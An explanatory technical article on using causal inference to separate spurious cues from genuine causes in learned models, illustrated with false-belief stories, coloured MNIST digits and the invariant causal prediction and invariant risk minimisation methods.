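# Using causal reasoning to separate spurious cues from genuine causes in learned models

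## Predictive cues, genuine causes and the false-belief test

To train a machine-learning model, developers collect inputs paired with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. Any feature of the inputs that predicts the answer helps the model match it, including features that have nothing to do with why the answer is right, which are called spurious cues. A feature is a genuine cause if changing it, with everything else fixed, would change the right answer. A learned rule that uses a spurious cue to reach the answer is called a shortcut.

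Bell and Wang (2026) repeat the standard example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Photographers mostly find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can usually tell them apart by the colour of the ground, but it then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system, gives an exact way to describe this mistake. Since 2016, researchers have used it to find spurious cues and to make models depend on them less.

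The same difficulty arises with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict behaviour. Psychologists test it with questions about short stories, each with one right answer. A language model might reach that answer by tracking who saw what or by relying on a pattern in the stories' wording, and its score would be the same in both cases.

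### The Sally-Anne task

The best-known test of theory of mind is a puppet play. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it from an earlier one by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it.

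This is a false-belief task, which asks what a character will think or do when the character's belief is wrong. If Sally's belief were true, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble, without considering what Sally believes. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome gave the right answer, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. Baron-Cohen and colleagues had predicted such a gap from their hypothesis that autistic children lack a theory of mind. Inferring an ability from an answer assumes that there is no easier way to reach the answer, and the inference is only as strong as that assumption.

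When the play is written as a story, a model has easier ways to reach the right answer. The story mentions the basket before the box, so the rule "name the container that comes first" gives the right answer. The rule works for every story with the same structure, whatever the names and objects. But if Sally watches the move through a window, the right answer becomes the box, while the rule still gives the basket. What Sally saw is a genuine cause of the right answer, whereas the order of the containers is a spurious cue. Experiments from 2018 onwards found language models using shortcuts on such tests, though the logical problem exists whenever a shortcut is possible, even if no model uses it.

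### Why ordinary training does not tell cues from causes

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over the training data. The error on each example depends only on the model's output and the right answer, not on how the model arrived at that output. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

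In an invented set of a thousand false-belief stories, for example, the character is away when the object moves in half the stories (A = 1) and watching in the other half (A = 0). The right answer is the old hiding place (Y = 1) when the character was away and the new one (Y = 0) when the character was watching, so Y always equals A. The writers also tend to include the word "secretly" (C = 1) when the character is away and leave it out (C = 0) when the character is watching, so C equals A in 95% of the stories. The word never describes the move itself. A story may say that Anne is "secretly hoping for praise" as she moves the marble while Sally watches.

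| | Stories with "secretly" (C = 1) | Stories without it (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Character away, right answer is the old place | 475 | 25 |
| Character watching, right answer is the new place | 25 | 475 |

A model that answers by the character's absence makes no errors here, while one that answers by the word makes fifty. Training may still favour the word, because it is a single item in the text, whereas the model has to infer absence from several sentences. If the model could detect absence without fail, training might settle on that instead. Bell and Wang also cite work suggesting that current models tend towards simpler rules.

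Suppose that, at some point in training, the model judges correctly whether the character was away in 90% of stories, and that its errors are unrelated to the word "secretly". The character is away in 95% of stories that contain the word. If a story contains it but the model judges that the character is watching, the relative weights are 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for away and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for watching, so the character is in fact away about 68% of the time. The best guess therefore follows the word. By symmetry, it also does so in the opposite case, so the lowest-error rule available to this model ignores the character's whereabouts altogether. The model's judgement becomes the better guide only when it is more than 95% reliable. The algorithm is working as its designers intended, because it has minimised the error.

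The usual check doesn't expose the problem either. Developers score the model on examples held back from training, but those examples come from the same writers with the same habit. A model that bases its answers on the word scores 95% on them, but would score 50% on stories in which the word and the absence were unrelated.

### Where non-causal correlations come from

A cue can predict an answer without affecting it when a third variable, called a confounder, affects both. In the thousand stories, the confounder is the character's absence, which determines the right answer and also makes the writers more likely to use the word "secretly".

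Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. A model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the edge of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position indicated the hospital and therefore how common the disease was there. The hospital is the confounder, and moving the token would not change whether a patient has pneumonia.

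Selection can produce a correlation with no common cause at all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, work out the size of the effect for language data. They start from an ideal collection in which no single word carries any information about the answer: of the film reviews that contain "amazing", half are positive and half negative. Then a person builds a data set from it. Whenever a negative review with "amazing" turns up, the person rejects it with probability r and draws another. Out of 200 candidate reviews with the word, all 100 positive ones survive and 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones do. The positive share among the survivors is therefore

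P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r),

which runs from 0.5 when nobody rejects anything to 1 when the person rejects every such review. Writers who threw out about 95% of the drafts in which "secretly" stood beside a watching character would produce the 0.95 of the invented stories by this route alone. In causal terms, a candidate's survival is a common effect of its wording and its answer, and anyone who looks only at survivors will find the two tied together. Gardner and colleagues do not offer rejection as a theory of how people actually write. They offer it as an approximation of the result, and an important consequence follows from it: more data from the same source will not help. A larger sample estimates 1 / (2 − r) more precisely; it does not move it towards 0.5.

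That leaves chance. With enough features to look at, some will line up with the answer by accident. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It has about 28,000 distinct words. A significance test at the 1% level, run on each of them, would flag some 280 words even if no word had any real connection with the answer. So they compared each word's observed share p̂ of one answer with the share p₀ expected without bias (one third, for three answers), through the statistic

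z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, and they tightened the threshold to allow for all 28,000 tests. A very large number of words still exceeded it, among them words as plain as "for", "to" and "there". Accident does not explain those. The practical difference is that an accidental correlation tends to disappear in a fresh sample, whereas one that comes from selection or from a confounder returns for as long as the data come from the same place.

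### Interventions and adjustment

The table of stories doesn't record which variable affects which, and adding more rows wouldn't change that. Causal inference adds this information as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic shapes that make up larger graphs. In a chain, one variable affects another through a third. For example, eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. In a fork, one variable affects two others, as a confounder does. In a collider, two variables affect a third, as wording and answer both affect survival in the film review example.

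An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside, removing the causal arrows that normally determine it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast it with conditioning, which means looking only at cases where the variable already has that value. Their example is the correlation between ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Crime is low on days when sales are low, but shutting every ice cream shop would leave crime unchanged, because sales would no longer depend on the temperature.

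The graph for the thousand stories is a fork, with arrows from absence A to the word C and to the right answer Y. To find out what would happen to the right answer if somebody put "secretly" into every story, cut the arrow from A to C. Two quantities survive the cut. The share of stories with an absent character, P(a), stays the same, since nobody touched the plots. So does P(y | c, a), the way in which the right answer goes with word and absence together. And because nothing now connects the word with absence, the share of absent characters among stories with the word is simply P(a). Averaging over the two kinds of story gives the adjustment formula:

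P(y | do(c)) = Σₐ P(y | c, a) P(a).

Stories with "secretly" and an absent character always have Y = 1, and those with "secretly" and a watching character never do. So P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Setting C to 0 also gives 0.5, so the word has no effect on the right answer. The ordinary conditional probability is P(Y = 1 | C = 1) = 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. The two calculations differ only in how they weight absent and watching characters. Conditioning uses their shares among stories that contain the word, while adjustment uses their shares among all stories.

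Adjustment can reverse an apparent effect instead of removing it. In a textbook example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, patients who took a drug recovered less often overall than those who did not, but recovery rates were higher with the drug among both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%). Women were more likely to take the drug and less likely to recover whether or not they took it. Adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a benefit of five percentage points.

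All this depends on the arrows being right, which the data cannot confirm. Suppose the writers had picked the word first and built a plot to suit it. The graph would then be a chain from C through A to Y, with no arrow into C, and P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) would be 0.95 with no adjustment needed. The table of a thousand stories would be the same. The fork is still the right graph for an editor who changes the word in a finished story, because Sally stays out of the room whatever happens to the adverb. Pearl (2009) states in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

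The formula also requires that someone recorded the confounder, though there is some flexibility in which variables to adjust for. Under the back-door criterion, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe it, any set of variables will do if it blocks every path that begins with an arrow into the cue and includes nothing the cue affects. Adjusting for every available variable is not a safe alternative, because adjusting for a collider opens a path that was closed and can create a spurious correlation. For photographs or free text, nobody has a complete list of the relevant variables, so the earliest causal methods in machine learning looked instead for relations that stay stable across several sources of data.

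A different failure occurs when the cue and the cause always agree. At 95% agreement, 25 of the thousand stories pair "secretly" with a watching character, and the calculation above depends on those 25. At 99% there are five such stories, and at 100% there are none. P(Y = 1 | C = 1, A = 0) then becomes zero divided by zero, so the adjusted probability is undefined, and would remain so even with ten thousand more stories of the same kind.

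Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which requires that every level of the cue have some chance of occurring at every level of the confounder. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, an article on causal inference in anthropology, distinguishes two ways it can fail. Some combinations are impossible, such as a hysterectomy for a person born without a uterus, and the effect then has no meaning. Others are possible but missing from the sample. A story in which Anne secretly hopes for praise while Sally looks on is of the second kind, because someone could write it. Until someone does, "answer by absence" and "answer by the word" give the same answers on every available story, so no training algorithm can use its errors to choose between them.

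### What makes the answer right, and what the output depends on

The calculations so far concern the right answer. The model's output is a separate variable, Ŷ. A model's reliance on a feature is the degree to which changing the feature changes the output, whether or not it changes the right answer. For a model that answers based only on the word "secretly", P(Ŷ = 1 | do(C = 1)) is 1 and P(Ŷ = 1 | do(C = 0)) is 0, so the model relies on the word completely, even though the word has no effect on the right answer. For a model that follows Sally's whereabouts, the word affects neither the output nor the right answer.

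To establish what makes an answer right, a researcher has to know the task and either reason from its rules or supply a causal graph. The researcher can test what an output depends on by deleting the word from a story, running the model again and comparing the outputs. This requires no adjustment for the writers' habits, because the researcher sets the word directly. The experiment works even at 100% agreement, where the data can't show what makes an answer right.

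Whether a cue is spurious and whether a model relies on it are separate questions. High reliance is not a fault in itself, since a good model should depend heavily on whether Sally saw the move. A model may also not have learned a spurious cue that is present in the data. Gardner and colleagues analyse the data and the models separately. After finding the suspicious words in SNLI, they gave a trained model inputs consisting of a single word. The model gave an answer a higher probability when the word had a strong statistical link to that answer than when the link was weak. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". For a second model, trained on another data set of the same type, it was 2.2 points. The models had therefore learned the links, though to very different degrees. However, one-word inputs are very different from the training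 data, so the results are little evidence of how much the same words affect the model in a full sentence.

### Disagreement over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a correlation without causation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, starts from this definition and attributes them to coincidence or an outside variable. Pearl goes further and concludes that "spurious correlation" is itself a causal concept, which cannot be defined from a distribution of data alone.

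Most machine-learning researchers mean something else by it. Bell and Wang went through 287 papers on the topic and found 12 that used a causal definition. The rest justified the word by what a correlation does in practice. In 126 papers a spurious correlation was one that fails on new data, and in 104 it was one with no relevance to the task. Another 80 papers appealed to social harm and 53 to the fact that a human would not use the correlation. (Some papers gave more than one reason.)

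A cue can be spurious in one of these senses and not in another. The range of the tides rises and falls with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious by the statistical definition. But it is dependable, and Bell and Wang note that a model could use it to predict tides fairly well. Online posts that mention certain minorities really are more often abusive, so a filter that relies on the mention will keep finding abuse at a better rate than chance, but it will also delete harmless posts by and about those minorities. Such a cue largely passes the test of new data but is seriously flawed by the test of harm.

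Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They hold that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the answer is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. They grant that "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, but consider it misleading for testing whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. This standard is sensible for building tests, but it differs slightly from the causal one. Changing "amazing" to "dreadful" in "the acting was amazing" changes the right answer, so the word is a genuine cause in that sentence. "Secretly" can also be a genuine cause. In "Anne secretly moved the marble", it implies that Sally did not see the move, so deleting it may change the right answer. Deleting it from "Anne, secretly hoping for praise, moved the marble as Sally watched" does not change the answer.

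Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". They have a strong case for photographs. In one of their examples, a picture from a standard collection shows a man holding up a tench, and whether the man is background depends entirely on which labels the collection's makers chose to allow. A false-belief task leaves less to judgement, because the test's designer specifies in advance that the answer follows from what the character has seen. Anyone can then change a word, apply the rule again and find out whether the correct answer changes. How much a stable cue matters is still open to judgement, because it depends on how the score will be used. If a model is right 95% of the time because of an adverb, somebody who only wants correct answers to stories by the same writers may be content with it, but a psychologist who wants to know whether the model attributes beliefs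 learns nothing from that score.

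## Causes as the relations that stay stable across settings, 2016 to 2019

The thousand false-belief stories all came from one group of writers. Suppose a second group writes another thousand, again with the character away in half of them, but uses "secretly" less consistently, so that the word matches the character's absence in 80% of stories instead of 95%. Among stories with the word, the right answer is the old hiding place 95% of the time in the first collection and 80% of the time in the second. Among stories with an absent character, it is the old place every time in both. Someone with no causal graph and no idea what the stories are about could see from these figures that only the relation between the character's absence and the answer stayed the same.

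An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, country, year or laboratory condition, and some correlations may differ from one environment to another. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen built a method on comparing environments in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), which appeared in a statistics journal in 2016. The method relies on the principle that the relation between a variable Y and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs other parts of the system, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. Economists had discussed this property since the 1940s under the name "autonomy". Peters and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, searching data for relations that stay the same across environments and treating those as candidate causal relations.

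Looking for relations that stay stable across environments replaces some of the knowledge that adjustment requires. Researchers don't have to draw the causal graph or know which variables changed between environments, but they do have to know which environment each example came from and assume that Y arises from its causes in the same way in all of them. Machine-learning practitioners often discard the record of where examples came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This removed the evidence of which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

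### Invariant causal prediction

The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction, takes a list of measured variables and a target Y. For every subset S of the variables, it fits a linear regression of Y on S and examines the residuals, which are the differences between the actual values of Y and the predicted ones. If S consists of exactly the direct causes, the regression has the same coefficients in every environment, and the residuals are just the noise in Y, with the same distribution everywhere. In the faster of the paper's two versions, the researcher fits one regression to all the data, then compares the mean and the variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the rest. A subset fails if the differences are too large to put down to chance. The final answer contains only the variables that appear in every surviving subset:

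Ŝ = ⋂ {S : the test does not reject S}.

The method takes the intersection of the surviving subsets because the data do not show that a variable is a cause if any of those subsets omits it.

In the paper's illustration, Y has two direct causes, X₂ and X₃, and the data also include X₄, which is not a direct cause. The data come from two environments, one with an intervention on X₃. Only two subsets, {X₂, X₃} and {X₂, X₃, X₄}, have a stable relation to Y across both environments, and their intersection is the correct set of direct causes. X₃ alone fails because its coefficient differs between the environments. X₄ alone has a similar coefficient in both, but it fails because the variance of the residuals changes.

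The method comes with a guarantee. Let S* be the true set of direct causes, and suppose that the test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α. Then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

If S*, the set of true causes, passes the test, then the intersection of all the passing subsets contains only members of S*. S* passes with probability at least 1 − α, so with α = 0.05 the chance of including any false cause is at most 5%. This bound holds however many subsets the researcher tests, because errors on other subsets can't add a false cause to the intersection if S* passes.

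Testing every subset takes a lot of computation. Peters and colleagues analysed 13 attributes of 4,739 American school pupils to find what affects whether they obtain a university degree. This meant testing 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed. Starting with no variables and adding whichever one most improves stability would take less computation, but *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) reports a simulation in which this failed. One of two true causes, taken alone, gave a slightly less stable relation than no predictor at all (0.1663 against 0.1617, where lower is more stable), so the search would not add it as a first step towards the correct pair.

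The guarantee also depends on how reliable the test is. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) studied a version that does not assume linear relations and found that two natural designs for the test rejected truly stable sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Peters and colleagues tested the linear version of invariant causal prediction on simulated data from 100 kinds of system. It kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, while every method they compared it with reached 40% or more in some systems. But its caution made it less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. It was the best method at this in 23 of the 100 systems, while a method that uses the shape of the noise was best in 54.

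They also tried the method on yeast, using activity levels for 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The normal samples formed one environment and the altered strains the other. The method predicted that one gene affects another in eight pairs that could be checked against held-back deletion experiments. Six predictions were correct, whereas guesses would be correct about 9% of the time, and no rival method got more than two of its top eight right. The result is impressive but rests on a small number of cases. They had also set the nominal chance of making any false predictions at 1%, yet two of the eight were wrong. They list hidden variables, non-linear effects and problems with the experiments among the possible reasons. When they accepted models that fitted less well, 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

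### Why the answer may be the empty set

With only one environment, the method never identifies a cause. There is no other environment to compare it with, so the empty set of predictors passes the test, which makes the intersection of all passing sets empty.

More environments do not always help. Take a chain in which V affects W and W affects Y:

V = noise, W = V + noise, Y = W + noise,

where each noise term is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In a second environment, something adds 5 to V. The empty set now fails, because the mean of Y moves from 0 to 5. The set {W} passes, with a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in both environments. But {V} passes too: substituting for W gives Y = V + two noise terms, so the coefficient is 1 and the residual variance 2 in both. No variable belongs to both {V} and {W}, and the answer is the empty set even with unlimited data.

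A third environment that adds 3 to W directly would settle the question. Predictions from V would then be too low by 3 on average, so {V} would fail. Only {W} and {V, W} would survive, and W is the only variable in both. Similarly, collections of stories that differ only in how often characters leave the room cannot show whether the direct cause of the right answer is a character's absence or what the character saw. Separating the two requires a collection in which some absent characters watch through a window.

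Peters and colleagues give a more awkward case, in which the environments include an intervention on each cause but the method still identifies no causes. Here Y = V + W + noise and W = −V + noise, so V raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through W. Without intervention, Y is the sum of its own noise and the noise in W. Setting V to 0 doesn't change this, while setting W to 0 makes Y the sum of its own noise and the noise in V. If the noise in V and the noise in W have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments, and the empty set passes the invariance test. This requires an exact cancellation, which Peters and colleagues regard as untypical.

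An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false causes, but it is not much use. Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, trace the problem to environments that act on too few variables or on uninformative ones. They propose a less ambitious target. They take the union of the stable sets that stop being stable when any member is removed, instead of the intersection of all stable sets. In the chain, these sets are {V} and {W}, so the result is {V, W}, and both variables affect Y, directly or indirectly.

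Patel works out which sets of variables have a stable relation to Y when the environments vary enough to change the relation for every set that omits a direct cause or includes something Y affects. The stable sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and nothing downstream of Y. The direct causes are the smallest such set, and adding any variable that Y does not affect, relevant or not, leaves the relation stable. Inferring stability from causation is therefore much safer than inferring causation from stability. Some authors still treat the two as equivalent. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes in a proof that any feature with a stable relation to the answer must be causal, which Patel's result contradicts.

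### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction requires a list of meaningful variables. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which causes anything by itself, and the number of subsets to test doubles with each added pixel. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn both the variables and the rule for predicting from them.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) returns to the example of cows and camels. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and green is strong in both sets but differs between them. A method that keeps the two sets separate can detect this variation and discard the link. The hope is that the remaining cues, such as the animal's shape, will also identify cows in pictures taken on a beach.

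Their method, invariant risk minimisation, divides the model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. Write Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for the average error in environment e of the model that applies Φ and then w. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

on condition that, in every training environment e, no other classifier would achieve a lower error than w with the same Φ.

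Minimising the sum alone is ordinary training. The condition adds a second level of optimisation, because checking it requires a separate minimisation for each environment. In the two collections of stories, a representation that passes on only the word "secretly" violates the condition, because the best classifier given that word assigns the old hiding place a probability of 95% in one collection and 80% in the other, so no single w is optimal in both. A representation that passes on the character's absence satisfies the condition. A representation that passes on nothing also satisfies it, since the best guess is then 50% in every environment, but it makes many more errors, so minimising the sum rules it out.

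A small linear system from the paper shows how strong the temptation is. X₁ affects Y, and Y affects X₂:

X₁ = noise of variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

The environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best coefficients for predicting Y are as follows.

| Predictors | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

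Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. But its mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, compared with less than 1 for the regression on both variables. Ordinary training therefore puts nearly all the weight on X₂. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, the prediction becomes roughly a million, but Y does not change.

Invariant causal prediction would fail here for a different reason. It requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, but the residuals from X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so it would reject the true cause. Invariant risk minimisation requires only that the best prediction be the same in every environment, so the amount of noise can vary.

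### The gradient penalty

Solving a minimisation inside another minimisation is impractical for a large neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and Rᵉ(Φ) is its ordinary error in environment e. The classifier is now a single number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies the prediction. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the error in environment e would change as w moved away from 1. If it is zero, rescaling the predictions slightly would not reduce the error there; otherwise, a different classifier would do better in that environment. Squaring the gradient stops a positive slope in one environment from cancelling a negative slope in another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

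In the linear system, the best predictor from X₂ alone on the merged data is about 0.968 × X₂. The slope of its error is +0.62 in the first environment and −0.62 in the second. These slopes add up to zero, so ordinary training leaves the predictor unchanged, but their squares add up to 0.78. The errors sum to 1.94, so the total is 1.94 + 0.78λ. Predicting with X₁, the cause, has errors that sum to 30 and no penalty, so its total is lower only when λ exceeds about 36. The only other linear combination of X₁ and X₂ with no penalty is the constant prediction 0, whose errors sum to 60.

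Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear representations, stability across the training environments carries over to new ones if there are enough training environments and they differ enough. The number needed grows with the size of the problem, though two or three were enough in their experiments. They could not prove the same for non-linear models such as neural networks. Later work found cases in which the penalty does not capture the stability it is meant to measure.

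### The coloured digits

The best-known experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) adds a spurious colour cue to MNIST digits. Images of 0 to 4 receive the label 0 and images of 5 to 9 the label 1. The experimenters flip a random 25% of these labels to get the final labels, then colour each image red or green, with each colour corresponding to one label. The colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

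A classifier that recognises every digit perfectly scores 75%, because the experimenters switched a quarter of the images to the other label, and there is no way to tell from the shape which ones they switched. They chose the colours after switching the labels, so colour gives some information about which labels were switched and is a better predictor than shape in training. A rule based on colour alone is right 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time on the test images.

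| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect shape classifier (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |

Ordinary training produced a model that mostly follows the colour. Its 87.4% training accuracy is slightly higher than any rule using colour and shape could achieve on average, so it must also have memorised some of the training images. Invariant risk minimisation lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. The resulting model still relied partly on colour, because its accuracy fell four points between training and test, while a model trained on grey images scored about the same on both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also reports that the model's predictions were not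 perfectly stable across environments, and suggests that the data may have contained too few extreme cases to correct this.

The experiment shows that the penalty can work in a neural network even when no one specifies that colour is the spurious cue. It is weaker evidence that this particular method is necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that an existing technique, which makes the features of each class look alike across environments, could in principle do equally well here because every environment has the same mix of digits. They expect that technique to fail when the mix changes.

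Researchers still use coloured digits, sometimes in modified form. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version in which colour is a genuine cause of the label, but the size of its effect differs between environments. This breaks the founding assumption that causes act in the same way everywhere, so a method that keeps only stable relations discards useful information.

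### How much the environments must differ

The same approach can be used with text if the environments differ in the right respect. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted cues in book reviews, news articles and film plots. In each collection they correlated the cue with the label in three ways: through the label itself, through a confounder and through selection. The correlation was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed in the test. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer. On the reversed test, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data it did worse in all nine, by between 2.2 and 11.7 points, because it gave up a cue that still works there.

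The choice of λ also matters more when the cue has a meaning of its own. In one test, most film reviews that mention Morgan Freeman are positive and most that mention Adam Sandler are negative. Under ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A λ of 100 cut this to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A λ of 10 barely changed overall accuracy but reduced the model's reliance on the names much less.

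When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two environments identical, the method lost its advantage and fell back to ordinary training. Even a small difference in the cue's strength between them often helped, and larger differences generally helped more. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations, where such methods are most fragile when varied environments and data are both scarce.

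In these experiments the researchers knew the cue and varied its strength. Nobody has done that for a cue built into a test's format. If every false-belief story in every collection names the original container first and has an absent character, the rule "name the container that comes first" is exactly as stable as the rule based on what the character saw, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by comparing the collections.

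## The limits of stability and the methods that use no causal model, since 2020

Invariant risk minimisation began with a guarantee for linear representations and an encouraging experiment on a neural network, but no theory covered neural networks. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gave the first formal analysis of the method for classification, and most of its results were unfavourable.

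Rosenfeld and colleagues divide the features of each example into stable ones, whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment, and varying ones. The model receives a mixture of the two and has to recover the stable ones. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the method and not from small samples.

### How many environments the linear case needs

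In the linear setting, if the training environments outnumber the varying features, then, apart from degenerate cases, any useful representation that meets the invariance condition uses none of the varying features. Otherwise, some representation meets the condition, uses the varying features and makes fewer errors than the best rule based on stable features alone, so the method favors it.

The proof works by finding a mixture of cues whose variations cancel. Suppose two collections of false-belief stories contain two numerical cues, each with random noise of variance 1. The table gives each cue's average value in stories where the right answer is the old hiding place. The signs are reversed when the right answer is the new place.

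| | First training collection | Second training collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cue | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second cue | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum of the two | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Each cue alone violates the condition because its link to the answer is stronger in one training collection than in the other. The sum of the cues has the same average and variance in both, so one classifier is optimal for both. Answering by the sign of the sum is right 98% of the time in training, while a stable feature with average 1 and variance 1 would be right only 84% of the time. In the new collection, the rule based on the sum is right 24% of the time. Training on all three collections would have ruled it out, since no weighting of the two cues has the same average in all three unless both weights are zero.

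By this count, the coloured digits were an easy case, with two training environments and one varying cue. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more varying features than environments. For example, X-rays from five hospitals may differ in more than four ways.

### A neural network that meets the condition only on familiar data

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that looks stable in training and fails elsewhere. They treat the varying features of an example as coordinates, so that the examples from each training environment cluster around known centres. They then draw a ball around each centre, large enough to contain nearly all of its cluster. The representation passes on only the stable features for examples inside the balls but all the features for examples outside them, where the classifier uses the varying features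 just as it would after ordinary training.

Hardly any training data lie outside the balls. With 100 varying features, and balls whose radius is about 1.4 times the typical distance from the centre, the bound in the proof is at most about four examples in a million. The gradient penalty is therefore close to zero. But if a new environment's centres are moderately far from all the old ones, almost all its examples fall outside the balls, where the model relies on the cues. If the cues' correlation with the label is now strongly reversed, the model gets about 97% of the answers wrong.

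This proves that a bad solution can score almost perfectly, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. The result still seriously limits what anyone can guarantee, because the condition constrains the model only where there are training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, ordinary training should do just as well.

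### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure that affects the practical penalty but not the original condition. They reduced the coloured digits to two binary features, shape and colour. The penalty leads to the right solution in the original setting, where shape matches the label in 75% of images. It fails when shape matches the label in 90% of images and colour matches it in 80% of images in one training environment and 75% in the other.

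Here the model outputs a number whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the confidence. The table compares three solutions, assuming unlimited data. Loss is half the squared error.

| | Ordinary training | Shape only | Very large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when shape and colour agree | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Confidence in shape when they disagree | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss, first training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
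| Loss, second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss when colour matches in 10% of images | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

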